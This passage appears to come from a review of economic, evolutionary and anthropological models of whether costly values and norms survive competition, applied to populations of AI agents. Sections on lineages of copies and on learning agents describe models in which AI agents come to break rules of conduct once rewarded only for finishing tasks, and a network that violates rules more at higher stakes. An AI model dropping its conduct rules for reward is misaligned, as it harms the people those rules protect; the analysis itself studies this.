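This result is about as close as economics comes to a proof of the strategy-stealing assumption, but it applies to a rather mild form of competition. The model assumes that traders can insure against every possible outcome, that they cannot rob each other or start wars, and that none of them rules out a possible event. It also assumes that total consumption stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley warn that the conclusions may fail if the upper bound rises too quickly, as it might well do in an economy of fast-multiplying AI agents.

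If investors cannot insure against everything, accurate beliefs may not be enough for them to survive either. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up the price of an asset. Investors who see that it is overpriced may sensibly consume more now and save less, and saving less then drives them out of the market.

Unlike a taste for music, a value that limits how an owner invests can lower the owner's returns. In the simplest version of the model, traders divide their savings among outcomes in proportion to the probability they assign to each. An owner who disapproves of an asset and gives it 40 percent of the portfolio, when the odds justify 50, therefore holds the same portfolio as the trader with the wrong beliefs and loses the same 0.020 a year. An owner who refuses to hold the asset at all loses everything in the first year when only that asset pays.

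How an agent is funded also matters. An agent that lives on its own earnings falls behind its competitors slowly, but one that needs outside capital may never get started, because investors with accurate beliefs who care only about returns will not fund an agent that earns less than it could. Such an agent can get funds only from an owner who enjoys the music.

### Preferences that rivals can see

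Traders in those models affect each other only through prices. But when agents deal with each other directly, an agent's known values can change how others treat it. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) built this into what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents act on whatever preferences they have, but selection depends only on the resulting material payoffs.

A small game in which two agents work on a joint project illustrates the effect. An agent that puts in effort *x* while its partner puts in *y* earns *x*(10 + *y* − *x*), so each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. A selfish agent maximises its own earnings by choosing *x* = (10 + *y*)/2. Two selfish agents each settle on an effort of 10 and earn 100.

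A caring agent adds half of its partner's earnings to its own when it decides what to do, so it chooses *x* = (10 + 1.5*y*)/2. If its partner is selfish and can see this, the caring agent settles at an effort of 14 and the selfish one at 12. With its partner at 12, the caring agent could earn 121 instead of 112 by cutting its effort to 11. But its partner works at 12 rather than 10 only because it expects a caring agent to put in more.

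| What an agent earns | Selfish partner | Caring partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 100 | 144 |
| Caring agent | 112 | 200 |

Whichever kind of partner it meets, a caring agent earns more than a selfish agent would with the same partner, so in a large population caring spreads until every agent has it. In a market of only two agents, the opposite can happen. When a caring agent meets a selfish one, theselfish agent earns 144 and the caring agent earns 112, so an owner who copied the higher earner would copy the selfish agent.

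If partners cannot see an agent's preferences, the advantage disappears. A rare caring agent among selfish ones has partners who expect it to be selfish and put in an effort of 10. It puts in 12.5 and earns 93.75, less than the 100 that selfish agents earn with each other. A hidden selfish agent among caring ones has partners who put in 20. It puts in 15 and earns 225, more than the 200 that caring agents earn with each other. Partial visibility may be enough to preserve the advantage, though. In this game, a rare caring agent earns more on average than the selfish agents if partners recognise it in a little over a third of its dealings and it can tell when they do.

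Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied a much wider range of games and found that when agents can observe each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its members reach an efficient outcome. When agents cannot observe preferences, the population is stable only if its members behave as payoff-maximisers would in equilibrium. Which of these results applies to AI agents depends on whether other parties can inspect the agents' values.

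*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) bears most directly on values that lead an agent to give up profit. It shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's view of its own payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the agent. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) explains why. A slight departure from the most profitable action barely reduces profit, because profit is nearly flat around its peak, but it can cause a much larger change in the other side's behaviour. The 2006 paper also shows that, under fairly strong conditions on the game, selection takes the population to one particular degree of distortion from any starting mix that includes every type.

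Their results give a condition for the direction in which a disposition will evolve. Selection favours concern about a partner's earnings when more effort from one side makes effort more worthwhile for the other, as in the joint project. It favours spite when more effort from one side makes the other's less worthwhile, as when two firms fill the same market. In that market, a firm known to enjoy its rival's losses produces more, and the rival cuts back.

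How much an agent values its partner's earnings also matters. An agent in the joint project that valued them as much as its own would earn exactly 100 with a selfish partner, no more than if it were selfish. The mechanism also gives no advantage to a private taste. If no one treats the musical trader differently because of its music, the music has a cost but no indirect benefit.

### Copies that share their luck

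In some desert plants, only part of the seed germinates each year, so one drought cannot kill all of it. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In an average year the plant would do better if all its seed sprouted, but growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year with no survivors would end its line.

Copies of one AI agent can be in the same position as the seeds, because a new platform policy or a flaw in their shared weights affects them all at once. This is why a lineage in the model by Brennan and colleagues does best to split its copies 80–20 between the task and the rule of conduct, matching how often the environment rewards each. However, a single copy that chooses between the two at random with those odds succeeds in only 68 percent of generations (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

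Suppose that eight of ten typical generations reward the task and two reward the rule, and that each successful copy leaves *m* successors while the others leave none. A lineage that splits its copies 80–20 between the task and the rule grows by a factor of *m*¹⁰ × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067*m*¹⁰. One that splits them 90–10 grows by a factor of *m*¹⁰ × 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0043*m*¹⁰. The second lineage grows more in each of the eight task generations, but it falls further behind in the other two and ends up 36 percent smaller than the first.

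Brennan and colleagues prove that the growth a lineage gives up is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between how often the environment rewards each action and how often the lineage takes it. If *p* is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task and *f* is the share of copies that do it, the loss per generation is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.9, this comes to about 0.044 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. After 100 generations, the 90–10 lineage will typically be about 1 percent as large as the 80–20 one. The same formula measures an investor's error in the survival index, because dividing copies between two actions is mathematically the same as dividing wealth between two bets.

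These results depend on all the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy served its own client, and clients judged independently, about 80 percent of the copies doing the task would succeed in every generation, and the fastest-growing lineage would always do the task. If the copies share one verdict in half of all generations and receive separate verdicts in the rest, a lineage grows fastest with 88 percent of its copies doing the task. If they share a verdict in only a tenth of generations, that figure rises to 97 percent. Rules of conduct therefore do better when one authority judges every copy than when many separate customers do, even if both reward good conduct equally often.

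Hedging can also sustain helpfulness towards people, but only within narrow limits. In Lo and Zhao's model, people restore helpful copies first after a shared failure. Suppose that such a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening in each training cycle, that helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, and that people offer no other reward. If people judge perfectly and copies cannot restore themselves, selection favours helping in 2/10, or 20 percent, of cases. This falls to about 8 percent if people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below roughly 86 percent. It is also zero, even with perfect judgement, once a lineage can restore itself at about a fifth of the human rate.

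Rewarding copies directly for helping works much better in this model. If people reward helpful copies in ordinary times by enough to offset what they lose by helping, selection favours copies that always help.

### Rules that agents learn and rules that designers build in

The models above take an agent's behaviour as given, but Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from experience. It starts undecided and does the task with probability (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times it has met that kind of situation and *k* is the number of those times the task brought the reward. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded only good conduct, it breaks the rule about 1 percent of the time.

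Suppose the owner then trains the agent further with an automatic scorer that checks only whether it finished the task. After 100 of these new encounters, the agent breaks the rule half the time. If someone checks one decision at each encounter, they will more likely than not find a violation by the twelfth. An agent that has had 1,000 encounters of good training takes 1,000 new encounters to start breaking the rule half the time, but the first violation is likely to be found by the thirty-seventh. Ten times as much good training therefore makes the reversal take ten times as long but delays the first violation only about threefold.

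That resistance comes entirely from memory. An agent that, after each encounter, moves a tenth of the way towards whatever that encounter rewarded will reverse within seven encounters, no matter how long it was trained before.

The same erosion can happen without retraining. Suppose each lineage in a population has a fixed habit, and these habits are spread evenly from "never do the task" to "always do it". If only selection changes the lineages' numbers, the population's average behaviour follows exactly the same formula as the learning agent's. An owner who never edits an agent but keeps copying those that finish the task therefore erodes good conduct at the same rate.

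One way to resist this pressure is to give the agent one fixed weight for the task and another for conduct. Brennan and colleagues show that as long as the task has some weight, a large enough gain from it makes a violation almost certain, even where people never reward violations. Honesty that depends only on a heavy weight therefore fails when the most money is at stake.

No reward can lead an agent to break an absolute prohibition, and later training cannot undo it. Whether the prohibition is worthwhile depends on how sure the designer is that people never reward the prohibited task. If they never do, an agent that starts undecided commits about 4.5 violations in 139 encounters. A strong initial bias towards good conduct, equivalent to 10,000 earlier encounters, reduces that to 0.014. But if 100 copies are running and a single violation shuts down the whole deployment, even the strongly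 biased version has only a one-in-four chance of lasting that long, whereas a prohibition removes the risk.

If the designer is wrong, a lineage that obeys the prohibition eventually dies out. When people reward the task in 5 percent of cases, this takes 20 encounters on average.

The policy of always refusing dies out because, in the model, a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no successors, which is harsher than most markets. Suppose instead that a copy that refuses a task people wanted loses only half of its successors, while a copy that commits a violation still loses all of them. Always refusing is then the fastest-growing policy whenever people reward the task half the time or less. A strict principle can therefore survive selection if the penalty for keeping it is mild and the penalty for breaking it is severe.

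Brennan and colleagues tested some of these ideas on small neural networks. The networks faced 144 situations that differed in the value of the task and the seriousness of a violation, and in 60 of them the environment never rewarded the task. One group was trained to predict which action the environment would reward. Another was trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely after it earns a reward. Within each group, some networks kept training on their whole history, while others trained only on the latest observation.

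Only the predicting network that rehearsed its history came close to the split that maximises a lineage's growth, with a loss of about 0.001 nats. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that earned a reward more often, which is best for a single copy but ruinous for a lineage. Their loss exceeded 1 nat and was still rising.

After this training, the environment began to reward only the task. The predicting networks that did not rehearse were breaking the rules almost every time after fewer than four encounters per situation. The one that rehearsed broke them 12 percent of the time after 21 encounters. The REINFORCE network that rehearsed kept following the rules without exception in these familiar situations. But in a test before the rewards changed, it chose the task over the rules 69 percent of the time when the stakes were twice the highest it had met in training,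 so its behaviour in familiar situations was a poor guide to its behaviour at higher stakes.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers trained each one separately, so they did not compete. The experiments provide evidence on whether a rule survives a change of training, which is only one way an owner can remove a value. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar test on a language model.

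### When chance outweighs the cost

Most of these models assume very large populations, in which the fitter variant reliably becomes more common. In a small population, random drift can outweigh a small disadvantage. Population geneticists often study this with the Moran process. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy that replaces another individual picked at random. As a rule of thumb, selection has almost no effect on a trait that reduces fitness by a fraction far below 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size.

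Suppose that half of a population of agents are musical, and that music lowers their fitness by 1 percent. The process continues until one type has taken over completely:

| Number of agents | 1/*N* | Chance that the musical type takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 48.7 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 37.7 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent |

The musical type is nearly as likely to survive as the plain one among ten agents, but the same small disadvantage almost certainly eliminates it among a thousand. Drift offers no lasting protection even in the small population, where the musical type still disappears slightly more than half the time.

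*N* has to count the units that succeed or fail separately. If an owner keeps or deletes ten thousand copies together, they count as one. An industry that runs billions of agents could therefore have a very small effective population if a handful of firms make all the decisions, and the agents' values could depend largely on accidents at those firms.

Luck in returns has a similar effect. Suppose that the plain and musical traders use different strategies, and that their returns vary independently by about 20 percent a year. It would then take about 960 years for the musical trader's expected shortfall to equal one standard deviation of luck. An owner who looked only at the traders' accounts could not tell within a working lifetime that the music cost anything. But if both agents make identical trades, their luck cancels out, and the owner can see the cost in the first year's results.

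## Models of norms, punishment and signals in groups

In most of the models above, agents do not punish each other for dropping a value that lowers its holder's payoff. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added punishment in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Whatever a norm requires, members who keep it do better than members who break it if the punishment for breaking it reduces a member's payoff more, on average, than keeping it does.

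Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, give a version in which keeping the norm pays when

*Np*(1 − *e*)*ρ* > *C*.

Here *N* is the number of members, *p* is the share of them who punish, *ρ* is what each punisher takes from a rule-breaker, and *C* is the cost of keeping the norm. Members fail to do what they intend with probability *e*.

Suppose an exchange makes each of its 20 agents open the day with a declaration that no program reads, which costs each agent 10 a day in lost trading. Each punisher fines an agent 1 for skipping it, and lapses happen 2 percent of the time. If all 20 agents punish, skipping saves an agent 10 but costs it 19.6 in fines. Declaring pays as long as more than half of the agents punish.

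The norm's benefit to the group does not appear in the inequality, because an agent that breaks the norm shares in the benefit anyway. A rule against defrauding clients and a rule requiring fraud would therefore both be stable under the same condition as the declaration. Having no norm is also stable, because where nobody punishes, the first agent to make the declaration spends 10 and gets nothing.

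### Who pays for punishing

Suppose imposing a fine costs the punisher 0.5. When all 20 agents intend to declare, they together lapse 0.4 times a day, so each punisher spends about 0.2 a day on imposing fines. An agent that makes the declaration but never fines anyone saves that 0.2. If owners copy whichever agents earn the most, such agents multiply until fewer than half of the agents punish, and then skipping the declaration also becomes profitable.

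Henrich and Boyd reject three common answers to this problem. The first is that the state does the punishing, but that only moves the burden elsewhere, and many small societies cooperate with little help from a state. The second assumes that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but even a tiny loss brings the problem back. The third is that members punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, but Henrich and Boyd doubt that people do this.

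Their own answer is that people copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. Without punishment, this conformity could preserve the declaration only if it carried at least half the weight in deciding what agents copy. At that strength, no new practice could spread, however profitable it was. In the example, a weight of 1 percent is enough to preserve punishing, because an agent that stops punishing gains only 0.2 a day, whereas one that stops declaring in an exchange without fines gains 10.

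If agents also fine those who fail to fine, the weight on conformity needed to protect this second stage of punishment is less than half a percent, because two lapses must coincide before anyone has to act at this stage. Each further stage cuts the required weight by more than half. Any conformity at all will therefore stabilise punishment at some stage, which makes punishing at the stage before it worthwhile, and so on back to the norm. The argument requires lapses to be rare, with fewer than one per round in the whole group.

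Conformity can also make up for fines that are too small. If the declaration cost 25 a day, it would not pay even if everyone punished, but a conformity weight of about 18 percent would keep it going. Henrich and Boyd suggest that something similar may explain why Americans pay more tax than their fear of punishment would justify.

Owners of AI agents create conformity when they install whatever configuration most other owners use, and work against it when they copy the top earner.

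Other models reduce what punishers lose or increase what they gain. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), people can signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only when enough others are willing too. Each punisher loses less as more take part, as Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* explains. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, members punish only some of the time. If each member of a group of 25 has a 10 percent chance of punishing a given free rider, there is about a 90 percent chance that somebody will. Cooperation in the simulations reached nearly 95 percent.

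*When Punishment Pays* points out that punishing can be in the punisher's own interest when the same players meet repeatedly. An agent that gives up 0.5 to stop a colleague's fraud comes out ahead if it was losing 0.1 a day to the fraud and the two will work together for another month. This does not explain why agents would enforce useless norms. Nobody benefits when a colleague resumes the morning declaration, so punishing the colleague to bring that about gains the punisher nothing. Unlike conformity, which can sustain the punishment of any behaviour, self-interest sustains only the punishment of behaviour that harms the punisher.

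Experiments with people suggest that the cost of punishing affects whether groups keep cooperating. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed groups of players through successive generations. The starting groups of ten contributed about 45 cents each per round to a common pool. Contributions stayed high when it cost 1 cent to punish someone, but when it cost 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations.

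People may also be more selective about what they punish than "anything else" implies. Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, held the cost of punishing fixed and found that onlookers mostly punished players who failed to cooperate, and did not punish unusual behaviour more than common behaviour. People may therefore be unlikely to punish someone for breaking a norm when doing so harms nobody, at least among strangers.

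### From keeping a norm to caring about it

Enforcement can also change what agents want. In Henrich and Boyd's account, once a norm has taken hold, members who lapse less often pay fewer fines, so genes that make people prefer to keep the norm can spread. In the exchange, an agent that lapses 1 percent of the time instead of 2 percent spends an extra 0.1 a day on declarations and avoids about 0.2 a day in fines.

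An agent could lapse less by valuing the declaration for its own sake. Fines can therefore make it advantageous to hold a non-instrumental value, even a pointless one. The advantage ends when the fines do, and an agent that still cares about the declaration after everyone has stopped punishing loses 10 a day.

### Selection among stable norms

Many different norms can be stable, so punishment alone does not determine which one a group will have. Two exchanges with identical agents could settle on different norms because of small accidents early on. If one exchange's norm then leaves its members better off, competition between the exchanges can spread that norm. Henrich and Boyd describe three ways this can happen. The better-off group may grow faster, defeat others in war, or attract imitators because its members visibly do well.

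The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates what happens inside groups from what happens between them:

*W̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* Δ*p*).

Here *p* is the share of a group that keeps a norm, *W* is the factor by which the group grows, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and a bar marks the average over all groups, weighted by size. The covariance is positive when groups with more norm-keepers grow faster. The last term is the growth-weighted average of the changes inside groups, and it is negative when the share of norm-keepers tends to fall within them.

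Suppose two exchanges of equal size have no punishment. Keeping a rule lowers an agent's growth factor by 0.1, while every agent's growth factor rises by 0.5 times the share of agents in its exchange that keep the rule.

| | Exchange A | Exchange B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share keeping the rule at first | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth factor | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Share keeping the rule afterwards | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

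The share of rule-keepers falls in both exchanges but rises overall, because the exchange with more rule-keepers grows faster. The difference in growth adds 3.0 percentage points to the overall share, and the declines within the exchanges subtract 1.3.

In examples of this kind, the rule spreads when *bF* > *c*, where *c* is the rule's cost to an agent that keeps it, *b* is the benefit to each member if everyone keeps it, and *F* is the fraction of the variation in rule-keeping that lies between groups. In the table, *F* is 0.36, so *bF* is 0.18, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. If the agents then reshuffled so that both exchanges had 51.7 percent rule-keepers, *F* would be zero, and that share would fall by 2.1 points in the next round.

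The equation applies to any groups that differ and pass on their differences. Richerson et al. (2003) use "group selection", as Price did, to mean selection at any level above the individual. For norms among AI agents, the groups might be exchanges, firms or teams that clients hire as a unit.

### Adaptation has to outpace migration

Groups become more alike when newcomers bring other habits and members copy outsiders, so *F* can stay high only if something keeps the groups different. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which benefited people more than the other wherever it was common. People tended to copy someone they met if that person was doing better than they were. One in fifty of these meetings was with someone from another group.

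When people responded only weakly to differences in success, *F* fell to about 0.2. A norm costly in every group would then need a benefit at least five times its cost. In groups of 1,000, the same weak imitation would give an *F* of about 0.025, and the benefit would have to be forty times the cost. When people responded strongly, *F* stayed near 0.8 regardless of group size, because newcomers soon switched to the local norm.

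Strong imitation helps a norm only if its followers do better than others in groups where the norm is common. If followers do worse in every group, strong imitation removes the norm from all of them, and the groups no longer differ. Punishment or conformity therefore has to make the norm stable within a group before competition between groups can favour it.

Strong imitation can also keep a useful norm from spreading beyond the group where it began. A few members of another group may copy it, but they soon give it up because it does not benefit them while it is rare there. In the simulations, the norm spread when groups without it were more likely to collapse and survivors from a single group resettled the empty places. Boyd and colleagues chose a collapse rate roughly in line with field data on tribal societies. The norm can also spread if people copy only a few neighbouring groups, because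 a successful group may then influence a neighbour enough for the norm to take hold there, and that group may influence the next in the same way.

The norm must first become common somewhere. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where a few low-status fishermen cooperate with each other. A change in the weather makes fish the village's main food, so everyone starts copying the fishermen. The villagers pick up the habit of cooperating along with the fishing skills, and cooperation is soon common enough to benefit those who practice it.

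Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson argued in 2003 that competition between groups can also offset the disadvantage of punishing. Punishers earn less than others in their group, but only slightly less when violations are rare, and groups with more punishers lose fewer conflicts. In a later version of their simulation, with 128 groups of 128 people, about 90 percent of people cooperated and 40 percent punished. When imitation, group conflict and random change were all ten times weaker, only 30 percent cooperated and almost nobody punished.

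Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and their co-authors challenged this theory in four papers in 2007 and 2008. In their models, altruism can evolve less easily through cultural learning than through gene-like inheritance, and conformity does not help when groups re-form at random every generation. They also argued that punishment could evolve only if people inherited it together with cooperation.

Boyd and colleagues reply that these results follow from assuming that adaptation is slow compared with migration, or that groups mix completely. In their simulation with fast adaptation, punishment survived even though people learned to punish and to cooperate from different people. They accept that both sets of models are logically sound, and that Lehmann's models may suit small groups such as bands and villages.

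The dispute therefore depends on how human groups behave. Boyd and colleagues cite an estimate that neighbouring nations differ at least ten times as much in culture as in genes. The boundary between Romance and Germanic languages is still roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, despite heavy movement across it. In a Fijian village of about 200 people, the chance that two villagers had learned about fishing, yams or medicinal plants from the same person was only 3 to 5 percent. This counts against the suggestion by Lehmann's group that a few prestigious teachers might make everyone in a large group alike.

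These facts are good evidence that newcomers adopt local ways quickly, but weaker evidence that competition between groups then selected the more useful norms. This is because a language boundary can last two thousand years without either language giving its speakers an advantage.

### A useless norm inside and outside its group

No single agent on the exchange can end the morning declaration, but competition from other exchanges could. The norm costs each agent about 10.4 a day, including the declarations, the fines for lapses and the cost of imposing those fines. An agent that drops it alone saves 10 but pays 19.6 in fines. Skipping the declaration would become worthwhile only if ten of the 20 agents stopped punishing at about the same time.

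A neighbouring exchange without the norm avoids the whole cost, so it can offer clients lower prices, grow faster and eventually buy the first exchange. In the Price equation for the declaration, the term for changes within groups is positive and the covariance term, which measures selection between groups, is negative.

The second effect may take a long time. Suppose that 2 percent of exchanges with the declaration fail each year, compared with 1 percent of those without it, and that copies of randomly chosen survivors replace the failures. If half of all exchanges have the declaration at first, that share takes about 68 years to fall to a third. So a norm's age is weak evidence that it does any good.

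Fines work only on agents that stay. If agents can move freely, they will leave unless the exchange is worth at least 10.4 a day more to them than its rivals are. Free movement therefore limits how burdensome a useless norm can be, and the limit is lower when rival exchanges are nearly as good. Art and care for the weak face the same limit if they bring the group nothing, although members who value them will accept a greater burden before leaving.

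### Signals that pay only for the committed

Some costly practices may persist because they show who can be trusted. A costly signal works only if sending it benefits those who are committed but not those who would fake commitment. Suppose an exchange admits only agents that first destroy 30 units of their own money. An honest agent expects to earn 10 units a year there for ten years. A dishonest agent can steal 20 units before the others expel it. The honest agent would gain 70 units by joining and the dishonest one would lose 10, so only honest agents apply.

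Any price between 20 and 100 would have the same effect, and so would paying 30 for a concert. Signalling can therefore support a taste for music, but only because concerts cost money. The exchange could switch to burning money without losing any information.

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) used a similar idea to explain why religious groups with strange and seemingly wasteful rules succeed. He treated a religion as a club whose members benefit more when the others take part more. But a member can enjoy the company, the singing and the mutual help while contributing little, and contributions are hard to measure. It is much easier to check whether someone follows a dress code or avoids certain foods.

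Suppose a club has four selfish members with $10 each. The club doubles whatever they contribute and divides the total equally, so a member who contributes a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back. Everyone therefore keeps their money and ends up with $10. Now suppose the club requires odd clothes that put off outsiders, so that a dollar kept for use outside the club is worth only 45 cents. Contributing is now the better choice, and all four members end up with $20. Even if the clothes cost each member $3, everyone has $17, which is more than before.

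At 55 cents, keeping a dollar would still pay slightly more than contributing it, so the rule can help only by keeping free riders away. Someone who plans to contribute nothing will prefer an ordinary club if they expect the same contributions in both, because their own money is worth more there. Oxford University Press (2013) describes a laboratory test by Iannaccone and co-authors that used groups with this rate.

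In the four-person example, this screen is rather weak, because a free rider loses only $4.50 by joining the strict club and gains $5 from each additional member who contributes everything. Once the strict club has attracted even one more contributor than the ordinary one, free riders will want to join it. The sacrifice therefore needs to grow as the club becomes more attractive. Field studies of communes have looked at how the sacrifices required of members relate to a commune's survival.

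In the 45-cent club, nobody actually suffers the penalty on kept money, because everyone contributes. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, show that the same can be true of honest signals in general. The biologist Amotz Zahavi had proposed that signals such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they are wasteful. Lachmann and colleagues show that honesty depends on how much more it would cost to send a false signal. Their simplest example gives a signal *s* from an animal of quality *q* the cost

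*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and ∞ if *s* > *q*.

Every animal then signals its true quality and loses nothing by doing so. The paper also proves that smooth cost functions can make honest signalling almost harmless to the signaller, as long as they rise steeply enough for signals just above its true quality. The exchange could do something similar by taking a deposit of 30 and returning it to agents that stay honest. A dishonest agent would still lose 10, while an honest one would only go without its deposit for a while.

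The deposit works only if the exchange can detect dishonesty. Lachmann and colleagues use this to explain why sparrows have cheaper signals than peacocks. A male sparrow's black bib shows how well it fights, and another sparrow can test the claim by attacking it. A peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before mating, so the tail has to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals when they will meet only once, when nobody can verify the claim, or when the gain from lying exceeds any likely punishment. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* similarly finds that cheap signals can evolve between individuals with opposed interests if they interact repeatedly.

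Signalling can harm honest individuals even when others can check the signal. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, for example, honest birds get into harmful fights. Signals that are kept honest by being hard to produce have a different weakness, because selection favours anyone who finds an easier way to produce them. Punishment by the receiver keeps signals honest for longer, since the sender cannot reduce it.

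Signalling may therefore not protect values that consume resources, because it gives a group a reason to keep a wasteful practice only until someone finds a less wasteful test for the same quality. Direct inspection of agents by Bostrom's auditor would be such a test. Members who also value the practice for its own sake might continue it afterwards, but it would then use resources without being needed as a signal.

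### Cheap rules that show whether anyone enforces them

Arbitrary norms might help a group in another way. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) begins with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and smoke these as well as the shafts. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Other villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. The paper calls such requirements "silly rules", meaning that breaking one does no direct material harm, though the rules may matter a great deal to those who follow them.

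In the model, people in a group of 100 meet in random pairs. One person in each pair is the potential victim of an outsider who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is the kind of person who punishes, and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gains or loses nothing.

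Ignoring any other losses, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from what they see and leave for good if staying no longer seems worthwhile. Silly rules let them learn without risk. Meetings about silly rules are added to the important ones, so a group in which 90 percent of meetings concern silly rules has ten meetings for every important one. If silly rules don't lower members' payoffs, then as these rules become more common, uncertainty about enforcement eventually stops lowering payoffs too.

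Punishers do lose some payoff, however, because they have to signal in every meeting that they will punish. In the first simulations, 60 percent of members punished and everyone was already fairly sure of it, so members learned nothing from silly rules, which only added to the losses from signalling. When signalling lowered a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per meeting, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while those with the fewest kept their members.

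With 60 percent punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.2 to a victim and nothing to a bystander, so each member gains 0.1 on average. A punisher who signals in ten meetings for every important one loses 0.2 by signaling, more than the 0.1 it gains, so it is better off leaving. As punishers leave, membership becomes less valuable for everyone else. If each signal reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.0005 instead, ten signals would reduce it by only 0.005.

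The researchers then made members less confident in their estimates of the share of punishers, without changing the true share. For a confident member, one unpunished violation lowers the estimate from 60 percent to 59. For a less confident member, it lowers the estimate from 60 percent to 40, so a little bad luck can drive people out of a group that is working well. When signalling was a small enough burden, about three quarters of the groups with 90 percent silly rules still existed after 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors first lost most of their members.

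When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because members were now worse off staying and found that out faster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later helped test a related idea by giving learning agents a harmless taboo.

In the model, arbitrary norms have a function that does not depend on their content, so a group could replace one silly rule with another and learn just as much. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying them. Only outsiders obey or break rules, and their payoffs are not counted, while members give up some of their payoff only to signal that they will punish. The model therefore suits a rule about the colour of feathers, which takes almost no effort to follow, better than the Awá men's hours of work on arrows they will never shoot.

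## Historical and cross-cultural studies of ritual, taboo and art

Researchers can record both what a commune demanded of its members and how long it lasted. Members share work and property, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and the commune falls apart if too many do. If Iannaccone is right that strange and wasteful rules keep free riders out, communes with more of these rules should last longer.

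### Nineteenth-century communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested this prediction on 83 American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They searched historical records for what each commune required of its members, such as giving up alcohol or certain foods, handing over personal property, dressing in a particular way, abstaining from sex or avoiding outsiders. They then counted the requirements, so requiring celibacy added no more to a commune's total than banning tobacco.

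On average, religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones and lasted longer. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but the number of demands had no clear relationship with survival among secular communes.

The result for secular communes is hard to explain with Iannaccone's theory. A ban on drinking should deter free riders whether the commune's reasons are religious or socialist. If sacrifices worked only by deterring free riders, strict secular communes should have lasted longer too.

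Sosis's explanation is that sacrifices work when members consider them sacred. People expect a secular rule to produce results, and drop the rule or leave if the results disappoint them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge made the related argument that members of a religious commune expect their rewards in the next life, so a bad harvest does not prove that they made a mistake.

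Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, adds that the same ritual is more burdensome for sceptics than for believers, because believers have already given up much of what it rules out, while sceptics would have to go without things they still want. Performing a ritual may also strengthen belief, which would explain why many religions require private prayer. If this is right, strict rules help a commune only when its members value them for more than the commune's survival.

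The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Thirty religious communes is a small sample, and a few long-lived ones can strongly affect the result. Several of the best-known, such as Harmony, Zoar and Amana, consisted mostly of German-speaking immigrants. A shared language and few opportunities outside the commune could have made members more willing to accept strict rules and less likely to leave.

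Longevity could also produce strictness. A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to add rules than one that fails after two, and it leaves more documents that record them. This would normally link longevity to strictness among secular communes as well, so the absence of a link there counts against the explanation. But most secular communes failed within a few years, and a modest link would be hard to detect with so little variation in lifespan.

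### Communes in the 1990s

*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) lists several earlier studies that found that religious communes outlasted secular ones. In one study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Most of these studies did not control for other differences between the two groups.

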